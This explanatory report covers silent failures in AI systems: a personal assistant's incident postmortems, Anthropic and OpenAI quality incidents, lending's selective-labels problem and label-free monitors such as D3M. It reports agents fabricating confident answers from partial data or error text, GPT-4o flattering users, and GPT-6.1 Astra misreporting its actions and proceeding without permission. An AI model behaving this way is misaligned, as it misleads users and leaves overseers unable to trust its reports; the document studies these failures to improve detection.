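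Incomplete data can be harder to recognise than missing data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, asked an agent for a company's total revenue but let it read only half of the rows. The agent added these up and reported $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. Across 2,100 runs with a deliberate fault, the four agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26% of runs, depending on the model. They did so in 38% of runs where a tool returned partial data and 15% of runs where the computer refused access to a file.

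The study by Sethi and colleagues seems to contradict this, since cut-off replies misled their model only 3.5% of the time. But those replies broke off before the requested value, which made the gap obvious, whereas half a table can look complete. An insurance agent that added up half of a patient's bills would likewise produce a payment that looks reasonable.

### A fallback takes over

Engineers often give a program a second-best method to use when the first fails. This keeps the service running but removes the most obvious sign of the fault. If an insurer's database of clinics breaks down and the system switches to last year's copy, every claimant still gets a decision, but the system treats clinics that joined the network this year as out of network.

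In Wu's personal assistant, one component ran without its filter for five days, and nobody read its log message. The component looked for a file in three places, but the installation process had put it in a fourth. The tests passed because they placed the file where the code expected it.

Another fallback in the same assistant produced false content. A language model was supposed to write a weekly review, but the request to it failed. A simple program filled the review with leftover headings instead, and the status file still recorded that the model had written it. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

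### An error message loses its cause

An accurate error message can lose its explanation as it passes through several programs on the way to a person. The assistant's evening digest failed on two consecutive days because the backup model provider's free allowance had run out. The provider's reply contained this explanation, but the first program wrapped the reply in a general error, the second did not read the contents, and the third kept only the code and its standard phrase. The resulting alert was "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server received a bad response from another. Wu counts this as a silent failure because the alert did not indicate what to repair.

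Sometimes the message disappears altogether. One program in the assistant summarised the results of automatic checks. It counted checks marked "fail" but ignored those marked "error", which had crashed. The program could therefore report that everything was in order when many checks had crashed. In a related incident, 67 checks ran no code for months, and each counted as a pass, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field. The problem was discovered only when a new check did not detect a fault introduced deliberately to test it.

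An error message can also lose the flag that marks it as an error. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), common methods of connecting models to tools include this flag, and the connecting software should pass it on to the model. Without it, the model receives the error message as ordinary text and may treat it as information about the world.

### How an error page became a false industry report

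The assistant's report of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face began with such a message. Every night, the assistant goes through about 290 notes, has a language model pick out interesting points, and has a model combine these into a digest. On this occasion, the process went wrong as follows:

1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. A program crashed on this character while writing a request to the model, so the request was incomplete.
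3. The receiving program rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function wrote the message to the output channel that normally carried the model's findings.
5. The next program stored everything from that channel as findings.
6. A model received the error messages, along with an instruction to look for connections between subjects, and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face.
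7. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important repair was a small change that sends log messages to a separate channel. This breaks the chain at step 4, even if malformed characters keep arriving. Wu recommends this kind of repair because nobody can prevent every odd input, but the operator controls the programs that spread the effects.

Wu calls such a failure "fail-plausible". The user receives false evidence that all is well, whereas in an ordinary gray failure the observer lacks a signal of the fault. A user may ask why a digest failed to arrive, but has little reason to check a faulty one that is well written.

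The same assistant once stored an automatic alert in its chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. Another time, a model read a list of research papers relevant to the user's project and announced a software release that had never happened.

### Twenty-two incidents in eight weeks

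These cases come from a record of a single personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight model providers. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu wrote postmortems of 22 incidents in which the assistant failed while all its automatic indicators stayed green. They fall into five classes:

| Class | How the failure stayed silent | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
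| Platform quirks | Correct code met unexpected behaviour in the operating system or another app | 1 |
| Wrong assumptions | The code and its tests assumed conditions that did not hold in use | 4 |
| Lost errors | A program dropped an error message or its cause | 5 |
| Fabrication | The system turned bad input into plausible false content | 4 |
| Missed steps and blind tools | Someone forgot an operational step, or a diagnostic tool could not see the fault | 8 |

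The incidents contained at least 28 separate failures, as some involved more than one. Silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the model saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, accidentally using a name that had a special function. The file's contents made the assistant answer every message with a short acknowledgement code, which another program removed before delivery. The user received nothing for 13 hours, although each program worked as designed.

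Backups to an external disk failed silently for 60 days because the Mac's security system was blocking them. It also blocked the tools meant to find the cause, which returned empty results that the diagnostic software recorded as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the block in the operating system's log. The failures that stayed silent longest were generally in the connections between programs and their surroundings, where no test ran, rather than in complicated code.

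People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by noticing a problem with the output, such as a digest that seemed shallow or had not arrived. By the end of the study the assistant had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks, and these had kept passing during most of the incidents. The tests did poorly partly because of how Wu chose the cases, since a fault that a test caught in time would not have become a silent incident. The 70% figure is more informative because it compares ways of finding the faults that got past the tests. The figure may be lower for other systems, though, as few have an operator who reads the output so carefully.

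Tests also miss failures in other agent systems. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of work by seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the agents' insecure code could pass its tests. The study used sets of security tasks, so its failure rate does not apply to agents' work in general.

### Would better checks have helped?

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automatic checks in place at the time could have caught them. The checks would not have fully prevented any of the 15, though they could have given a partial warning in two cases. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem. Wu judges that the checks added after the incidents would at least partly block 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring.

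Wu concludes that checks are good at stopping known failures but poor at predicting new ones. Repairing a fault is not enough to keep it from recurring. In one case, the operator fixed a script that lacked a necessary line of code, but two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight other scripts. Once the operator had added an automatic check for a fault across all the code, that fault did not recur during the study.

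Both percentages need caution. The sample excluded faults that existing checks caught early, so the 0% does not mean that those checks prevented nothing. The 87% is a judgement by the people who built the new checks, made without measuring how many later faults the checks blocked. They did test the checks with 16 deliberate faults, ten of them copies of earlier incidents. The checks caught all 16 only after the operators had added more checks for the faults that got through at first.

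The study covers one system on one computer with one human operator. That operator and an AI assistant, Claude, investigated and classified the incidents without an independent reviewer, and Wu accepts that others might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents were silent. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, so it may be missing those that stay silent longest. The five mechanisms probably occur in many similar systems, but how often each occurs could be quite different.

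### Other catalogues of silent failures

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) study gateways, the programs that pass an application's requests to models from different companies. They call a failure loud if it triggers standard monitoring, for example through a crash or an error code. A silent failure returns a success code and passes every health check but damages the content.

The catalogue lists three loud failures and two silent ones. One silent failure comes from a public bug report. When a model requested two actions at once, a gateway gave both requests the same number, and the receiving program joined them into one unreadable instruction. An error appeared only at the next step of the conversation, which led the developers to look for a network fault. The other comes from the researchers' own stress test with a simulated model provider. Their program preserved context almost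 perfectly when it handled five conversations at a time. With 100 at a time, it mixed them up and its context-preservation score fell to about 28%, but it still reported success on every request.

Pandey and Singh argue that silent failures are the most serious because loud ones get noticed and repaired. This is plausible, but two examples cannot establish it. Loud failures can also go uncorrected. The "502" alert from the evening digest would count as loud under their definition, though it was no use to the person who received it.

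*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) presents a larger collection of 50 cases. Of these, 36 are documented incidents from sources such as court files, regulators' reports and company postmortems, and the other 14 are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised patterns of failure in companies. Of the 36 documented incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert went off and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. All five evaluation failures were silent, but none of the four infrastructure failures were. Serious incidents are more likely to reach a court or a regulator, so the 53% is not an estimate of the share of all AI failures that are silent. The collection also draws on the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software.

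Of the classes Bajaj describes, "operational" failures come closest to having no owner. They occur when nobody set up an alert, the alert went to the wrong team, or nobody had written down what to do. In Bajaj's example, a system's answers grow longer and slower, and the team finds out three weeks later from a backlog of support tickets. The paper's abstract describes the class as silent by definition, while the detailed description rates its detection as "delayed". All six operational cases are composites rather than documented incidents, so we can't tell from either label how long such failures last in practice.

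Bajaj also distinguishes two reasons for missing a failure. The information needed to detect it may be available but unmonitored, as with the personal assistant's unread log line, or the available information may be insufficient, however carefully someone examines it.

### The right answer arrives late or never

Lending is an example of insufficient information. The ground truth is whether an applicant repays, which a lender may not learn for years. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, a US lender, and has to leave out loans that had not yet ended in repayment or default. If a lender's model starts to misjudge applicants, it can approve many bad loans before the first of them defaults.

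A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. LendingClub's records for 2012 contain 53,367 loans with a known outcome, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications, or 86% of the total. Missed payments eventually reveal a bad loan, but nothing in the lender's results shows that it refused a reliable applicant.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), the problem was formally described in 2017, though credit researchers had studied it earlier. It also affects bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court.

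A German bank's records in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) show how little the known outcomes may reveal. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted (4.2%) defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would be 1.7% (169/9,780) if none of the 5,780 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 60.8% (5,949/9,780) if all of them would have. The bank refused the people it considered most likely to default, so the rate for all applicants is probably above 4.2%, but the repayment records cannot show by how much.

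Studies cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing a model only on accepted applicants can give a false picture of its accuracy for everyone who applies. Training only on accepted cases can also produce an inaccurate model, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the resulting model is arbitrarily far from the right one.

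Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which uses the records of accepted applicants to estimate how refused ones would have behaved. This requires assumptions about how the two groups are related. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* recounts that Crook and Banasik tested one such assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* reports more recent work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeated retraining with these methods can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases that a model finds, collapses, so a lender that watched only accuracy would think its model was improving.

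An insurer can check its denials more easily than a lender can check its refusals, because experts can usually tell from the file whether a policy covered a treatment. But if the insurer never reviews a mistaken denial and the patient never appeals, its records look the same as they would after a correct one. A lender cannot tell from its files whether its refusals were right. It would have to lend money to some of the people it expected to default.

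## Why did AI companies' tests miss faults that users noticed?

Wu's assistant had one user, who found most of its silent failures by reading its output. Anthropic and OpenAI have millions of users and teams of testers, but in three incidents they also released faults that their tests had not stopped and that users soon noticed. Both companies later published postmortems, or written accounts of what went wrong and what they changed.

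### Anthropic, August and September 2025: three faults at once

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's model Claude began to report that its answers had worsened. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, these reports at first looked like normal variation in feedback. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

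One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let a model take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to these servers, and the users received worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

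About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even if only 0.8% of messages go to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 independent messages has a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But the messages were not independent, because a follow-up usually went to the same server as the message before it. One person could therefore get poor answers for a whole conversation while a colleague saw nothing wrong. The problem was rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

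On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began to corrupt the model's output. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

The third fault was a bug in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible token, drops the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. The model is spread over many chips, which sort the probabilities together, and some steps of this calculation used more precise numbers than others. For example, probabilities of 0.412 and 0.409 are equal when rounded to two decimals but not when rounded to three, so two steps can rank the same tokens differently. In Claude's case, these differences sometimes caused the most probable token to be dropped.

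Engineers noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug. To save time, the system used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens, and under some conditions this shortcut returned completely wrong ones. The result depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations had run before, and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after users reported problems with that one too. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly slower method.

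Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and gives the change to a small "canary" group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task, and partly because a fault in 0.8% of requests can lower an average score by at most 0.8 points. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests and had not connected a jump in complaints on 29 August with the server change made that day.

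Afterwards, the company developed tests that better distinguish a working version from a broken one and added a pre-release check for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users, where the routing fault had occurred.

### Anthropic, March and April 2026: lost reasoning

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the tool, none of which affected customers who used the models directly.

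On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes spent so long reasoning that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. The tests had detected the drop in quality, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

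The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug that the tests did not reveal. While Claude works on a task, the conversation history includes its earlier reasoning, so that it can see why it made each edit. The system also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, which makes the next message cheaper. This copy expires after an hour without activity, and resuming a long conversation then becomes slow and expensive. The engineers therefore decided to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of the bug, the system deleted reasoning again on every later turn. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had started, repeated itself and made odd choices. The repeated deletions also made the temporary copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

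The bug got through several kinds of check:

- Human and automated reviewers read the new code and approved it. The fault lay in the way three parts of the system worked together, and a reviewer who saw only some of the code could easily miss it. When Anthropic later gave its model Opus 4.7 all the relevant code, the model found the bug, although the older Opus 4.6 did not.
- Automated tests passed. The bug appeared only in conversations that had been idle for more than an hour, and a test that finishes within minutes would presumably never get that far.
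- Anthropic's employees used Claude Code themselves, but two unrelated experiments interfered. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version.

Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a repair on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The company withdrew the limit on 20 April.

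A 3% drop is easy to miss because the margin of error is around 3.5 points on a test with 500 tasks and a score of about 80%. The computers that run the test can affect scores even more. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on one coding benchmark between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Running both versions on the same tasks and computers removes much of this noise, but the test still has to include tasks on which a length limit does harm.

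Anthropic did not publish what share of users each change affected. It promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to run a broad set of tests for every change to the standing instructions, and to release risky changes gradually.

### OpenAI, April 2025: users liked the flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and approved of impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines praising hunger. OpenAI did not say how many conversations went wrong in this way, but it reported in its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people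 used ChatGPT each week.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the cause. OpenAI trains a model partly by rating its answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this change and several others together weakened the main rating, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

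Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for a release measured flattery. A small number of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

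The user trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up clicks, the same signal it had added to training. A model that had learned to win clicks by flattery would do well in the trial.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. These emails came a month before the update, so part of the problem was probably older, and withdrawing the update could not have removed it. The investigation also makes the internal disagreement sound sharper than OpenAI's account does. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible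 for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled it because the trial showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that return rates had reportedly become a key measure of success.

OpenAI noticed the fault quickly after releasing the update. By Sunday, it was clear from users' feedback and internal signals, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. It then added tests for flattery to its release process and promised that bad behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

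### Why was it hard to learn from complaints?

| Fault | In use | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | No figure published |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | No figure published |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Most Claude Code users |
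| Lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions resumed after an idle hour |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code users |
| Flattery | 24 to 29 April 2025 | ChatGPT users in general |

OpenAI withdrew its update within five days, whereas Anthropic's routing fault lasted 30 days and its reduction in reasoning effort lasted 34. OpenAI had made one large change that reached all users at once and caused much the same symptom for each of them. In both of Anthropic's incidents, several faults overlapped, and each affected different people at different times. One user complained about forgetfulness, another about stray Thai characters, and a third had no complaint. Together, the reports looked like the random variation in complaints that Anthropic sees even when nothing is wrong.

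Engineers would have had to know which server or version each complaint came from to separate the faults. Suppose users normally reject 1% of answers, but reject 2% of those from a faulty group of servers. If that group handles 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.008%, which nobody would notice. Engineers who looked at the faulty servers alone would need only a few thousand answers to see that the rate had doubled.

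Anthropic's privacy rules limit its engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so in 2025 the engineers often could not examine the failing answers. Most users would presumably want to keep these rules, even though they make faults harder to find. But users can read their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes the company found.

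When users said in October 2025 that Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, had become worse, neither the staff's own use nor the main product statistics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company looked for the causes. It changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware behind it, and it moved all its employees to the setup that customers used. The engineers found several small faults rather than a single large one. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected under 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun to connect more outside tools to Codex, which tends to make results worse. The complaints helped show that something had changed but did little to identify the causes.

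Grouping the data by personality setting also helped OpenAI explain why its models overused the word "goblin". After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a check of the model's verbal habits showed a 175% rise in its use of "goblin". The rise did not seem alarming at the time, but it grew with later models. Engineers then found that the "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per answer elsewhere. They traced the habit to a rating that favoured playful language and, unintentionally, metaphors about creatures. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit.

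Anthropic says in its guide to testing agents that user feedback reveals problems nobody anticipated and comes with real examples. But few users send any, those who do are not typical, and they rarely explain why something failed. Anthropic also warns that when a company relies mainly on users to find faults, those faults harm users before the company learns of them.

### Criticism of the slow response

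Many users thought that Anthropic had taken too long to admit the faults of 2026. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Its executives later attributed the complaints to changes they had announced in a public list of updates, which were meant to speed up the tool and save tokens. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but called a month's delay "crummy". His team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks over the whole period, so it is not comparable with the 3% drop from one instruction.

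Anthropic answered that it began investigating in early March, but that at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. This explanation fits the facts about the lost reasoning. It is a weaker defence of the lower reasoning effort, because the company chose that change itself and users complained soon afterwards. Some customers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save money. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies that it ever degrades its models on purpose. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of its motives, so the postmortem does not settle this dispute for people who distrust the company.

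Users had also waited for details in 2025. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, the incident report *Model output quality* (2025) on Anthropic's status page said that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The figures of 16% and 30% followed on 17 September.

OpenAI responded faster, but critics found its first explanation too vague. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that nobody outside the company could tell how the model changed from day to day. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" but praised the longer one as comparing well with a good postmortem of a technical outage. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the effect to be subtle. Claude Code users made a similar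 complaint in 2026, and one asked Anthropic to at least tell users when it changes the standing instructions. Such notices would also help the company, because users could then report which change their trouble began with.

### Staged rollouts, and later incidents

In a staged rollout, a company gives a change to a small group first and extends it step by step if nothing goes wrong. It may also set a soak period, a minimum wait before the next step. A fault then reaches fewer people. Engineers can also connect complaints to the change, because complaints should increase only among people who have it. Anthropic promised both measures in April 2026 for any change that might make its models less capable.

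These measures are useful but would not have stopped every fault described here. Anthropic already used canary groups in 2025, and OpenAI tried its flattering model on a small group before the launch. A staged rollout reveals a fault only if the company measures something that the fault makes worse, and flattery improved the results that OpenAI measured. A company also has to recognise which changes are risky, and Anthropic regarded its server change of 29 August as routine.

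Similar faults have continued to reach users. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, reports that on 15 May 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, acknowledged two bugs that had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for 48 hours. In July, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Sottiaux's explanation that the model sometimes tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the computer's name for the user's home folder, made a mistake, and deleted the home folder itself. This mostly happened when users had given the model full access without the usual protections. A deleted home folder is much easier to notice than a slight loss of quality, and OpenAI needed only a handful of reports to find the cause.

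In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. In 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches. The 2026 decision suggests that the company kept its promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason not to release a model, at least when its tests could detect it.

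Complaints are best at revealing faults when people see a system's output often enough to notice a change. One Claude Code user quoted by InfoQ said that a person at the keyboard sees a drop in quality at once, while in an automated process it may stay hidden until several tasks later. The invented insurer's claimants would also struggle to notice a change, because each receives a single letter and has nothing to compare it with. If a fault raised the insurer's mistaken denials from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, the insurer would receive about three more appeals a month at the rate of appeal in KFF's data.

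## Can failures be detected when the right answer is unknown?

Since so few claimants appeal, the insurer might install a monitor, an automatic check that runs on every decision and flags those that may be wrong. The monitor doesn't have the right answers either, so it relies on indirect signs of error, such as an unusual claim, low confidence or a second model that disagrees. Each sign is informative only under certain assumptions, and even a good monitor raises many false alarms when failures are rare.

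### False alarms outnumber rare failures

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the insurer's wrong decisions and 5% of its correct ones. The table shows the results for a month with 100,000 claims, first at the present error rate of 3% and then at 0.3%, after a tenfold improvement. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong.

| Decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions flagged | Correct decisions flagged | Precision |
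|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,400 | 4,850 | 33% |
| 0.3% | 240 | 4,985 | 4.6% |

The monitor works equally well in both months. Its precision falls because there are far fewer errors to find, while the number of correct decisions it could flag by mistake is almost unchanged. To keep a precision of 33% at the lower error rate, it would have to flag only about 0.5% of correct decisions.

A monitor with low precision can still be useful if people review what it flags. At the 3% error rate, 7,250 flagged claims contain 2,400 errors, while 7,250 randomly chosen claims would contain about 218. But such a monitor should not reverse decisions by itself, since two out of three reversals would be mistakes.

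### Comparing new data with test data

The simplest monitors look only at the system's inputs. A drift test checks whether recent cases differ statistically from the cases used to test the system. One version trains a small classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and if the classifier does better than guessing, the data have changed. A drift test doesn't require knowing the right answers and can give a result within a day.

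Many of the changes that drift monitoring finds are harmless. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) found that a model's performance did not always fall when medical images drifted, and sometimes improved. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a fault that blanks out a whole group of data columns may hardly affect a model, while slightly outdated values in another column may do a lot of damage.

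Drift tests can also miss harmful changes. Suppose the insurer's new policies cover twenty physiotherapy sessions a year instead of ten, but nobody updates the system. The claims look the same as last year's, so the test finds no drift, even though many denials are now wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods try to estimate accuracy directly. A popular one is Average Thresholded Confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It would work like this at the insurer:

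1. On test claims with known answers, the system is wrong 3% of the time.
2. Engineers find the confidence level below which 3% of these claims fall, say 0.7.
3. Next month, they count how many new claims fall below 0.7. If 5% do, they estimate that accuracy has dropped to 95%.

The confidence scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the threshold is set from the test results. On a range of image and text data, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method fails when a model's accuracy falls but its confidence does not. For example, a system that matches a clinic to the wrong database entry may report with high confidence that the clinic is outside the network.

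Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. In the example of the new policies, two months can have identical claims and system outputs but different right answers. A formula that uses only the claims and outputs gives the same estimate for both months, so it must be wrong for at least one.

Leest and colleagues show how much the assumption matters. Their example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. The records may show less listening because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a fault in the data pipeline has replaced some listening counts with zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before. The researchers simulated both situations and a mixture, and tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on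 a scale from 0 to 1. Importance weighting assumes the customers have changed, and gives more weight to earlier customers who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport assumes only the records have changed, and matches each new record to an old one with a known outcome.

| What really changed | Error if one assumes no change in the score | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
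|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held. When both things changed, each did worse than assuming the score had stayed the same. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording faults inside the data pipeline, reproducing them on old cases with known outcomes, and measuring the effect. In their experiments this generally gave better estimates, but it works only for parts of the pipeline that engineers have set up to report faults.

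### Disagreement between models and the D3M algorithm

Models that fit the same training data equally well tend to agree on familiar cases and to differ on unfamiliar ones. Growing disagreement may therefore be a better warning than a change in the data, because it should appear mainly where the change affects the predictions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a monitor on this idea in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. Their algorithm, D3M, has three stages:

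1. **Train.** Engineers train a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single set. The average over this range gives the model's own prediction. Drawing scores at random from the range gives alternative predictions, as if from slightly different models.
2. **Calibrate.** The program takes a random batch of m held-out cases of the familiar kind. It draws K sets of alternative predictions, calculates for each set the share of cases on which it differs from the model's own predictions, and keeps the largest share, φ. It repeats this for many batches, which shows how large φ gets when nothing is wrong.
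3. **Deploy.** The program calculates φ in the same way for a batch of m new cases. It raises an alarm if φ is at or above the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration values. With α = 0.10, that means a value in the top 10%.

None of this requires the right answers for the new cases, and the last stage doesn't need the training data either, which helps when those data are medical records. Even when nothing has changed, about a fraction α of batches will cause a false alarm. An insurer that tested one batch a day at α = 0.10 would have about three false alarms a month.

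The mathematical guarantees concern an idealised D3M, which considers every model that does well on the old data and finds the one that disagrees most with the model in use. If a shift is harmless, the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If a shift is harmful and raises the largest possible disagreement, the method detects it with high probability, given enough new cases. Both results assume that the rule connecting a case to its right answer has not changed, so D3M would again miss the insurer's new policies. It can also miss a harmful shift when the model in use is poor, because the alternatives may already disagree with that model so much on old cases that the shift cannot raise the maximum. The alarm rate then stays close to α however many cases arrive. The practical version samples models at random instead of searching through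 all of them, and some of the sampled models do not fit the old data well, so the guarantees apply to it only approximately.

The researchers tested D3M on hospital records from the GEMINI collection, using a model that predicts which patients will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on data from each later half-year. Patients and treatments changed over this period, particularly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's performance hardly dropped. D3M raised few alarms, while methods that measure the distance between old and new data raised many.

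To create a harmful shift, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in more and more patients over 85. The model's performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change, but so did all the methods they compared it with. Its advantage on hospital data was therefore in avoiding false alarms. It is less certain whether D3M would detect a harmful change that arose naturally in a hospital, because the researchers had to create this one.

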